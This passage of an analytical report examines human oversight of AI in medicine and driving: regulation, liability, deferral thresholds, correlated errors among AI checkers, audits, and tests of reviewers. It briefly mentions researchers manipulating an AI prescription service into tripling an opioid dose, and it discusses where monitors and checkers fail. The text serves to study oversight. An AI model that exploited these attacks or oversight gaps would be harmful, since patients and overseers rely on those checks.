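The high-risk duties, including Article 14, do not apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
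- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, which include medical devices.

The duties for medical devices could still change. Orrick reports that the European Commission can limit how the Act applies when a product's own safety law has equivalent requirements for AI.

COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* also lists vehicles under the 2028 date, but Article 14 does not bind carmakers directly. Instead, the Act requires the Commission to take Article 14's requirements into account when writing the rules for approving vehicles. Article 14 alone therefore does not give European drivers a right to a stop button.

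### The American test of independent review

In the United States, whether software that supports clinical decisions is regulated as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. Under a 2016 law, such software is exempt if it meets four criteria. One denies the exemption to software that analyses medical images or signals, so AI tools that read head scans and electrocardiograms are devices regardless of who uses them. Another requires that the software be intended to let a health professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations (as worded in Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*), so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on them when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

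The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restated this test in guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). According to the CITI Program, which trains researchers, the guidance recommends that developers explain in plain language whom the software is for, what information it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what its limitations are.

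Suppose software recommends a drug to a family doctor because a published guideline recommends it for patients with certain test results. The doctor can independently review the recommendation by checking the patient's results against the guideline. But this is hardly a task that only AI can perform, since the doctor could have found the guideline without the software.

Now suppose the recommendation depends on a pattern across 200 items in the patient's record that no guideline describes and no doctor could work through. Even if the developer discloses all 200 items, the training data and the results of a large trial, the doctor learns how often the software is right, but not whether it is right about this patient. To act on the recommendation, the doctor would have to rely primarily on the software, which the test does not allow. An AI-only task could pass only if the doctor could quickly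 check the answer, as with the Jacobian counterexample.

Lack of time can also make independent review impossible. The FDA's 2022 guidance considered time-critical decisions under a different criterion, but the 2026 version considers them under independent review, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA still has not defined "time-critical". One of its examples of a device, quoted in Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, is software that predicts a patient's risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

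The test depends on what the developer intends, which leaves a gap. Software intended for dermatologists might qualify because they can review its reasoning, but it might then be used by a family doctor who cannot review it.

Software that fails the test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, reached clinics this way, although their staff could not read its photographs. This approach is sensible for AI-only tasks because a trial with hundreds of patients can measure an error rate that a doctor cannot measure from one patient.

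The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly, and Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not discuss such software. Hashem Zikry, an emergency physician who also works for the AI health company Counsel Health, argued in the Los Angeles Times that the most autonomous clinical AI is therefore "the least regulated". He accepts that the FDA's full rules presumably apply to it, so he is mainly objecting that the agency has not made its position clear.

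### Whether an AI can hold a medical licence

Approval as a medical device shows that software is fit for a stated use, whereas a medical licence, which a board can revoke, lets its holder practise medicine. Utah waived some of its rules so that an AI system could renew prescriptions, but did not give the system a licence. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in January 2025, would go further by letting an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved it.

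Supporters can make a strong case for licensing AI to do AI-only tasks. If no physician can check the system's decisions, requiring a physician's signature adds delay and cost but catches few errors. A licence could limit the system to one medical condition, require supervised practice first, and let a board suspend every copy at once if patients are harmed. The JAMA viewpoint co-written by the investor Vinod Khosla, quoted by TechTarget, predicts that AI alone will probably provide better care in "cognitive medical functions" than physicians working with AI. If that is right, requiring a physician to approve each decision could make care worse.

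The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of American physicians, opposes licensing AI as an independent provider. A March 2026 proposal to its members, AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), called for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". In June the AMA adopted policies that AI should be an assistive tool overseen by physicians, not an autonomous decision-maker. In November it announced a further policy on the limits of AI's role, under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI".

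Physicians have a financial interest in keeping AI from competing with them, but there are other reasons for caution. An exam for doctors tests a small part of what they need to know, and works because people who pass it usually know much of the rest. An AI system may pass and still make mistakes that no doctor would. In his article, Zikry mentions researchers who manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose. He wants independent evidence of safety, tests against deliberate attacks, a national minimum standard and malpractice law adapted to AI, but does not ask for AI to hold a medical licence.

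Supporters of licensing could draw an argument from the AMA's own framework for AI agents, released in October. Kallur reports in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* that the framework's central principle is that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". An AI system could in principle meet that standard without a physician's licence if a regulator defined what the system was allowed to do and withdrew permission when its performance fell.

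State lawmakers have mostly chosen to protect the human role. California passed a law in 2026 that requires health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*. A hospital can obey by letting its emergency physicians disagree with the tool, but a physician who cannot read head scans has no independent judgement of them for the hospital to protect.

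### Who answers for driving errors

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for a car that drives itself. It became law in May 2024, but the government planned to bring the full scheme into effect only in the second half of 2027. The Act applies to cars that can travel safely and legally with nobody controlling them or watching them in order to intervene immediately. It does not use SAE levels, but a Level 2 car does not qualify because its safety depends on a driver who watches the road.

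Suppose a car drives through a row of cones and injures a road worker.

| Situation | Who answers for the driving | Who pays the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | The driver | The driver's insurer, if the driver was at fault |
| Level 3, while the car is driving itself | The company that vouches for the system, not the person in the driving seat | The car's insurer, which can seek the money from whoever caused the fault |
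| Level 3, after the time to take over has run out | The person in the driving seat | The car's insurer |
| Level 4, with only passengers | The company that vouches for the system and the licensed operator | The car's insurer, as at Level 3 |

At Level 2, the driver must meet the standard of a careful and competent driver even if the car's driving has led them to trust it. The 21 drivers in Victor and colleagues' experiments who hit an obstacle while looking at it would have had a weak defence in a British court. But the Act puts some pressure on companies by making it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

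At Level 3, the Act calls the person in the driving seat the user-in-charge. They must be fit and licensed to drive, and they remain responsible for matters such as insurance, but they are immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. When the car needs them to take over, it issues a "transition demand". The demand must leave them enough time to get ready and take control, and their immunity ends when that time runs out. The car must also be able to cope safely if they fail to respond.

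If the car never recognised the cones, it would not issue a demand, and the user-in-charge would keep the immunity. This avoids the false assumption, listed by the EDPS, that an automated system will hand over control whenever it meets a situation it cannot handle. But a slow or confused user could still become legally responsible for the car before understanding what was happening around it. To make the rule fair, regulators would have to base the time allowed for taking over on slow drivers, not average ones.

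Under the British Act, a passenger in a Level 4 car with no user-in-charge has no responsibility for the driving. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for how the car drives. A licensed operator, which may be a different company, must detect and deal with problems during the journey. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information or give false safety information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Germany gives some of the operator's job to an individual, the technical supervisor.

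Under a 2018 law, which the 2024 Act amends, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself. They do not have to prove that the software was defective, which could take years and require evidence that only the manufacturer has.

The Act would not have protected the operator of Uber's car in Tempe, because she had the job of a Level 2 driver.

### Overseers who absorb the blame

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable for the Tempe crash. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Only the operator faced a criminal charge, although the accident investigators had also blamed Uber. Uber reached a settlement with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within weeks of her death, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they write that the law failed to hold the company accountable at all.

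The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, protecting the system and the company behind it. One of the paper's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions where they had little practice. Many accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had left them unprepared.

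Blame sometimes falls on the manufacturer instead of the operator. Automated software called MCAS pushed down the noses of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS cites these crashes to show how badly a division of work between people and machines can fail when pilots have too little training and information. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge of misleading regulators about the software. Investigators could trace the crashes to the company's documented decisions, but it is harder to trace the cause when a general-purpose AI system makes one wrong diagnosis.

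In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that people usually cannot do the oversight the policies require. He argued that the policies therefore give faulty algorithms undeserved legitimacy and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. The experiments on automation bias and rare errors support the first claim. The second is harder to test because it requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. Green would require agencies to show evidence that people can do the oversight before a system is adopted.

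Both criticisms apply to Britain's 2020 exam results. The regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that giving a person more influence over an AI system unavoidably makes it harder to trace responsibility when the system fails. If a physician only approves a finished diagnosis, the record shows exactly what the physician did, but the physician may have understood almost nothing about how the system reached the diagnosis. If the physician and the system exchange twenty questions and answers, the physician has more chances to catch a mistake. But each answer changes the next question, so even with a complete log, an investigator may be unable to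 work out whose contribution led to a wrong diagnosis.

The trade-off gives a misleading result when a physician accepts or rejects AI output on a task that only the AI can perform. The approval is easy to trace to the physician, which makes them an obvious person to blame even though they could not have recognised the error. Courts would need to ask what the overseer could have known as well as what they approved. The AMA's framework offers a reasonable way to do that. According to Kallur, it assigns accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The emergency physician has authority but little ability to recognise a particular error, so more of the responsibility would move to the developer and to the hospital that assigned the physician the review.

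Courts can also compensate victims without establishing which defendant caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues point to British cases in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers later developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Nobody could tell which exposure had caused the disease. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to how much it had added to the risk. Parliament changed the rule the same year so that a victim could claim the full amount from any one responsible employer. This protected victims whose other employers had gone out of business. A similar rule for AI could let a patient claim from either the hospital or the developer and leave the two to divide the cost.

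Liability also affects how overseers use their veto. Even a useful overseer rejects some correct outputs, which can delay care. If patients could sue over the delays, the overseer would have a reason to reject fewer outputs, and more errors would get through. On 9 November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy of seeking legal protection for physicians who reject an AI's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Under the policy, vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient.

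This would make it safer for physicians to reject advice, but might leave them liable when they accept it. A tool with a published error rate of 1% may not be legally defective when it makes one of those errors. If physicians were then liable for accepting the erroneous result, they would have a reason to reject far more outputs than is good for patients.

### Why someone should still answer

Even if these criticisms are right, people harmed by AI should have someone to turn to. If no person or organisation is named as responsible, the hospital might tell a patient that the software made the decision, while the developer says that the hospital chose to use it. For many solely automated decisions, the GDPR gives the people affected a right to human intervention, to put their side and to contest the decision. The person who handles the complaint need not be able to do the AI's task. For example,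 if a patient still has a severe headache after the AI finds nothing wrong on a scan, an emergency physician can listen to the patient and ask a radiologist to read the scan.

KFF also reports polling in which more adults were open to AI in health care if a human did the final review. Some may only want a person to take responsibility, but others may expect the reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital should therefore tell patients if the reviewer cannot judge the result.

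The named party also needs enough money to pay for the harm and enough control to prevent it from happening again. An individual overseer usually has neither. Under Britain's rules for driverless cars, an insurer pays the victim and a company answers to the regulator. Hospitals and AI developers could divide responsibility similarly and still punish an overseer who was reckless, such as one who approved results without opening them.

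## Safeguards that do not depend on the overseer's skill

If an emergency physician cannot tell when an AI tool has misread a head scan, the hospital can limit what the tool may do, have it refer cases it is unsure about to a specialist, check it with other software, or audit its results. These safeguards can protect the next patient, which blaming the physician afterwards will not do. They still need skilled people, but those people can work before the tool is used, afterwards, or on a small share of the cases.

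### Limits set in advance

In December 2025 the FDA (2025) cleared UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes. It works like this:

1. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting dose, the maximum dose, the target range for blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose.
2. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they took, by voice, by text or through a connected meter.
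3. The software applies the clinician's rule and gives the patient a new dose. Unless the clinician decides otherwise, each change is at most 20%.
4. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and directs them to medical care. Repeated reductions in the dose trigger a review by the clinician.

According to the law firm Steptoe, a language model handles the conversation, but a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. The language model therefore cannot create a dosing rule, though it could still transcribe a glucose reading incorrectly.

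The clinician could work out each dose but does not have time to talk to every patient every day. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar assistant on a smart speaker, randomly assigning 32 adults to the assistant or to usual care for eight weeks. In the assistant group, 81% reached their glucose target, compared with 25% in the usual-care group. The assistant changed each patient's dose 7.3 times on average, compared with 1.6 times for clinicians, so the benefit probably came from more frequent adjustments, not better judgement.

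The group using the assistant had 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar, and the group without it had 10. Nobody had a severe episode, but with only 16 people using the assistant, the true risk over eight weeks could be as high as 17%. UpDoc itself had no clinical trial before clearance, because the FDA judged it substantially equivalent to an existing insulin calculator.

A limit on each dose change does not limit the cumulative change. If a faulty meter kept giving high readings, 20% increases every three days would more than quadruple the dose in 24 days. The maximum dose is the protection against this. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a plan under which the company can change the highest maximum that clinicians may enter. The company does not have to apply for a new clearance if the change passes agreed tests. Someone therefore has to monitor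 the limits as well as the doses.

Limits can also become outdated. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an AI system can become unsuitable for a patient even if the software stays the same. A maximum dose that was safe in January may be dangerous in June if the patient's kidneys have started to fail. And a patient may ignore a dose that is within the limits. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* describes a trial of a calculator that adapted to each user with type 1 diabetes. People accepted 79% of its mealtime doses, compared with 94% of those from a simpler calculator, and their glucose control was no better.

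Preset limits work best when someone can specify safe values beforehand, such as a range of doses or a top speed for a car. They do little for the head scan, because "bleed" and "no bleed" are both permitted answers, even when wrong.

A hospital can also limit which actions an AI system may take. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) gives the example of an agent that helps discharge patients. The agent may read the patient's chart and compare medication lists by itself, and may draft instructions for a clinician, but it may never sign the discharge order, send the instructions to the patient or change a standing medication order.

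Liu and Liu propose recording such permissions and their conditions in an "automation scope of practice". *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how a hospital could write one. The hospital would divide the work into tasks and sort them by risk, urgency, ease of checking and need for a physician's judgement. It would then require more review where an error could be severe or irreversible, and decide who may act on each output. High-stakes judgements that are hard to verify would stay with physicians, which helps with the head scan only if the physician is a radiologist.

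Liu and Liu pair this document with an "autonomy safety case". *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that a safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Liu and Liu's version links each permission to evidence from the place where the system works and to the remaining risks. If the tool's error rate rose after an update, for example, the hospital could suspend the permission or return to requiring approval for each action. Liu and Liu acknowledge that their examples do not show that delegating actions is safe. Someone still has to collect the evidence that the two documents organise.

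### Handing over uncertain cases

Under deferral, a system hands over a case when its confidence is below a threshold. The case has to go to someone who can do the task, so the head scan tool should defer to a radiologist rather than the emergency physician. A driverless car that is unsure can ask remote staff or enter a minimal risk condition.

The threshold follows from the losses in the veto inequality. If the system's confidence in an output is c, accepting the output has an expected loss of (1 − c)·L, while handing it over has a loss of R. The system should therefore hand over a case when 1 − c is greater than R/L. If an error is 20 times as bad as a referral, the system should hand over every case where its confidence is below 95%.

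This works only if the confidence figures are accurate. A system is calibrated if, for example, 85% of the outputs it rates at 85% confidence are right. The table shows two hypothetical tools that each read 10,000 scans and make 100 errors.

| Reported confidence | Scans | Errors by the calibrated tool | Errors by the tool with confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8,000 | 8 | 60 |
| 98% | 1,600 | 32 | 25 |
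| 85% | 400 | 60 | 15 |

With a threshold of 95%, each tool refers 400 scans to the radiologist. If the radiologist reads them all correctly, this removes 60 of the calibrated tool's errors but only 15 of the other tool's. If one error is as bad as 20 referrals, the calibrated tool's combined burden of errors and referrals falls from the equivalent of 2,000 referrals to 1,200. The other tool's burden rises from 2,000 to 2,100, so the hospital would do better to use that tool without referrals. Raising its threshold to 99% would send the radiologist 2,000 scans and still leave 60 confident errors.

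Both tools are 99% accurate, so a buyer could not tell them apart by accuracy alone. Calibration is not enough either. A tool that reports 99% confidence for every scan and is right 99% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence cannot be used to choose which scans to hand over.

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Clinician's Veto* that AI should not prescribe autonomously without calibrated deferral, and note that language models tend to be overconfident. They surveyed 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs, and 67% would not permit AI agents to prescribe without calibrated deferral. The clinicians rated an agent with uncalibrated deferral as less safe than one with no deferral, and the example above shows that this can be true. But the survey measured opinions, not how safely such agents prescribe, and most of the respondents came from one university-associated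 hospital system.

The survey also asked what a clinician should see when the AI hands over a case. If the evidence did not clearly favour one treatment, 71% of respondents wanted a summary of the competing options. If the AI had seen too few similar patients, the most popular choice, at 47%, was the clinical data with no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues favour withholding the recommendation in that situation because it would have no sound basis but might still sway the clinician.

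Utah's prescription pilot provides some early data on deferral. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new laboratory tests, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations and wanted more information about the rest, which made up about 6% of all cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians did the reviewing. The state has begun an independent review.

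### A second system as a checker

Suppose two AI tools each misread 1% of head scans, and the hospital calls a radiologist whenever they disagree. An error gets through only if both tools make it. If their errors are independent, this happens in 1 in 10,000 scans (0.01 × 0.01). If their errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no connection and 1 means they always err together, the share of scans is 0.01² + r × 0.01 × 0.99.

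| Correlation between the tools' errors | First tool's errors that get through, per 10,000 scans | Errors caught | Correct results sent to the radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 89 | 89 |
| 0.5 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 20 |

Even with a correlation of 0.5, the second tool is useful. It catches half the errors, and half of the referrals are justified, compared with 12% for the human overseer in the earlier example. But a hospital that assumed the tools were independent would expect one error to get through, when about 50 would.

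Different AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend and warns that people may rely more on AI checkers just as the checkers become more likely to share the errors they are supposed to catch.

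*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an October 2026 test in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models may have outvoted better ones, but if the errors had been independent, the vote would probably have been more accurate than every model. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often did not select it.

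The problem extends beyond exam questions to forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared mistakes also distort measurements of accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones. A hospital therefore cannot rely on a second AI system to measure its scan tool's error rate unless the hospital has checked that system's verdicts against known answers.

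Checking an AI's output with a model from another company helps, but a check that uses different information is likely to be more independent, such as an ultrasound scan to check a finding from an electrocardiogram. Two tools that analyse the same head scan will both miss a bleed that the scan does not show. A simple program that blocks any dose above a fixed maximum will miss most prescribing errors, but it won't repeat a language model's error about the patient's history.

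### Audits of samples and outcomes

In an audit, specialists review a selection of cases, usually after the system has acted. In the second phase of Utah's pilot, physicians were to review every renewal decision for 1,000 patients, according to Healthesystems. Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would later review 10% of cases.

Audits need many cases to detect a change in the rate of a rare error. Suppose a system errs in 0.1% of cases, and an update doubles that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, auditors would have to examine about 9,100 cases and raise the alarm if they found 15 or more errors. If they checked 10% of cases, the system would have handled 91,000 by then and made about 182 errors, of which the auditors would have seen about 18. A rise from 0.1% to 0.12% would take about 165,000 audited cases to detect. Changes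 in common errors take far fewer, about 900 for a rise from 1% to 2%.

These figures assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they missed half, they would need to check twice as many cases. An audit therefore still depends on the auditors' skill, but a hospital without enough radiologists to read every scan may have enough to read a sample.

Checking a random sample of cases can reveal that a system often makes mistakes with a particular drug combination, and the developer can correct the problem for later patients. It does much less for patients who have already received the wrong prescription. With a 10% sample, about 90% of their cases go unchecked, and the check may come too late for the rest. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that the delay between an action and its discovery is what matters for safety. Its example is an AI agent that submits a wrong treatment decision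 to an outside system before any clinician has looked at the case.

An audit can also measure outcomes, which is especially useful for AI-only tasks because nobody has to be able to judge the original decision. A hospital could count the patients who return with a bleed within a week of the AI clearing their scan, just as insurers' researchers count crashes involving driverless cars. However, the count will miss patients who go to a different hospital, and it may rise just because the hospital is seeing older patients. Better decisions also don't always improve outcomes. A 2026 trial in Kenya found that AI improved diagnoses but did not significantly reduce treatment failure, according to Hindustan Times.

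### Testing the overseer

To find out whether a reviewer adds anything, a hospital has to measure the reviewer's hit rate and false rejection rate. It can plant errors among the reviewer's ordinary cases, as long as the errors never reach patients. If the reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured hit rate is 70%, but the true rate could be from about 46% to 88%. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60–79%.

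If the hospital plants an error in one case in 200, the reviewer must review 20,000 cases to see 100 planted errors. Planting errors more often gives a faster result but, because of the low-prevalence effect, makes the reviewer look better than they are. Pooling results from many reviewers helps to show whether the arrangement works, but not which reviewers perform badly. False rejections are easier to measure because a radiologist sees every rejected scan and can say whether the AI was right.

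Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the AI's own. Hospitals could reduce this problem by reusing real errors that audits have found.

If reviewers can do the task themselves, a hospital can also test them by having them practice regularly without AI and tracking their unaided results over the years for a decline. The Polish endoscopists' results make it less clear that such practice prevents a decline. An emergency physician who never learned to read head scans would need training first.

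Some researchers want such tests to be compulsory. While the EU's AI Act was still a draft, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed requiring randomised trials of whether people could successfully oversee each high-risk system. Under the proposal, nobody should use a system in its existing form if oversight could not prevent its biases. In an earlier experiment by the same writer, people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how it worked. The Act as adopted requires effective oversight but not a trial to demonstrate it.

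A trial before release would reveal a reviewer who catches nothing, but it would not show how well people oversee the system after a major update or a year of routine work. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues recommend measuring detected errors, overridden outputs and long-term results, and repeatedly improving the oversight arrangement. Banning every system that its users cannot oversee would go too far, because it would rule out AI eye screening in clinics where nobody can read the photographs, even though trials support it.

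### Interfaces for oversight work

Better software can make overseers' work less tedious, but there is little evidence that it helps them catch more errors. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* reports a three-month study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The 2,493 interactions were too many to review in real time, so each tutor read at least five conversations a week afterwards.

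The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. In the ninth week, the researchers introduced six changes.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued the control, and the work became more stimulating |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more like a community |
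| Comments on the tutors' feedback | Tutors found them useful but wanted them more often |
| One revision of the assistant based on the tutors' feedback | The purpose of the work became clearer, but tutors wanted continuous improvement |
| Messages to students | Some tutors used them to address specific problems, but students could not reply |
| A way to save conversations for later | Tutors said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |

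The researchers did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. The tutors also all knew enough statistics to teach the course. Someone who could not do the assistant's task might like the filter just as much but still not know which conversations contained mistakes.

The tutors sometimes gave contradictory feedback because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. An interface can show tutors where they disagree, but the people running the course have to choose the standard. Until they do, nobody can measure the tutors' hit rate, because it is unclear what counts as an error. Several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. The researchers warn that designing the work around this learning could make tutors less able to judge the assistant independently.

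In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in computer science and psychology had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. This approach is sensible if someone has already identified those weaknesses, but it can miss new kinds of error, so it works best alongside a random audit.

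### Whether to drop the reviewer

If tests show that the emergency physicians reject the scan tool's right and wrong results equally often, the hospital could stop asking them to review the results. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) argues for giving AI some autonomy of this kind. The JAMA viewpoint quoted by TechTarget, which predicts that AI alone will outperform physicians working with AI, supports going further.

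A practical reason to drop the review is that the time could be used to protect patients in other ways. Physicians who spend two minutes on each of 10,000 results spend about 333 hours in total. In that time, a radiologist could audit 2,000 scans at ten minutes each, more than enough to notice if a 1% error rate doubled. A radiologist's time may cost more, but a radiologist can recognise errors. Dropping the review would also mean that patients no longer believed a physician had checked the result, and that physicians no longer took the blame for errors they could not see.

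One objection is that a test may miss a small but worthwhile benefit. Suppose a reviewer catches 10% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs. In a test with 20 planted errors, that reviewer has about a 40% chance of catching at most one, and would then seem to be guessing. But if the system errs 1% of the time and an error is 80 times as bad as a referral, the reviewer is still worth having. A hospital should not drop the review just because a small test found no benefit.

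Reviewers may do useful things besides catching errors. One clinician in LaRocco and colleagues' survey pointed out that refill requests show how often a patient is seen and when they are due for follow-up. An automatic reminder could do much of this, but someone would have to set it up before the requests stopped arriving. The clinicians surveyed strongly opposed removing sign-off. Only 23.5% supported removing it even for refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions, and no more than about 5% did for new prescriptions.

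Becker's Hospital Review's *Beyond the Exam* objects on moral grounds that some clinical decisions must stay under human authority however capable AI becomes, because an AI system that does a physician's work well is still not accountable as a physician is. This is a good reason to make a named person responsible for choosing, auditing and, if necessary, suspending the tool, but a weaker reason to have an emergency physician approve each scan result, because someone who cannot judge the result has little real authority over it.

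A hospital can withdraw review in stages, as Utah plans to, and restore it if an audit finds more errors. This would fit the American Medical Association's framework, as described by Kallur. Withdrawal is easiest to justify when errors are minor, reversible and quick to show up in an audit. A missed brain bleed meets none of these conditions, but having an emergency physician sign off does not make one less likely. If the tool's error rate is too high to accept without a real check, the hospital needs a radiologist to read the scans.
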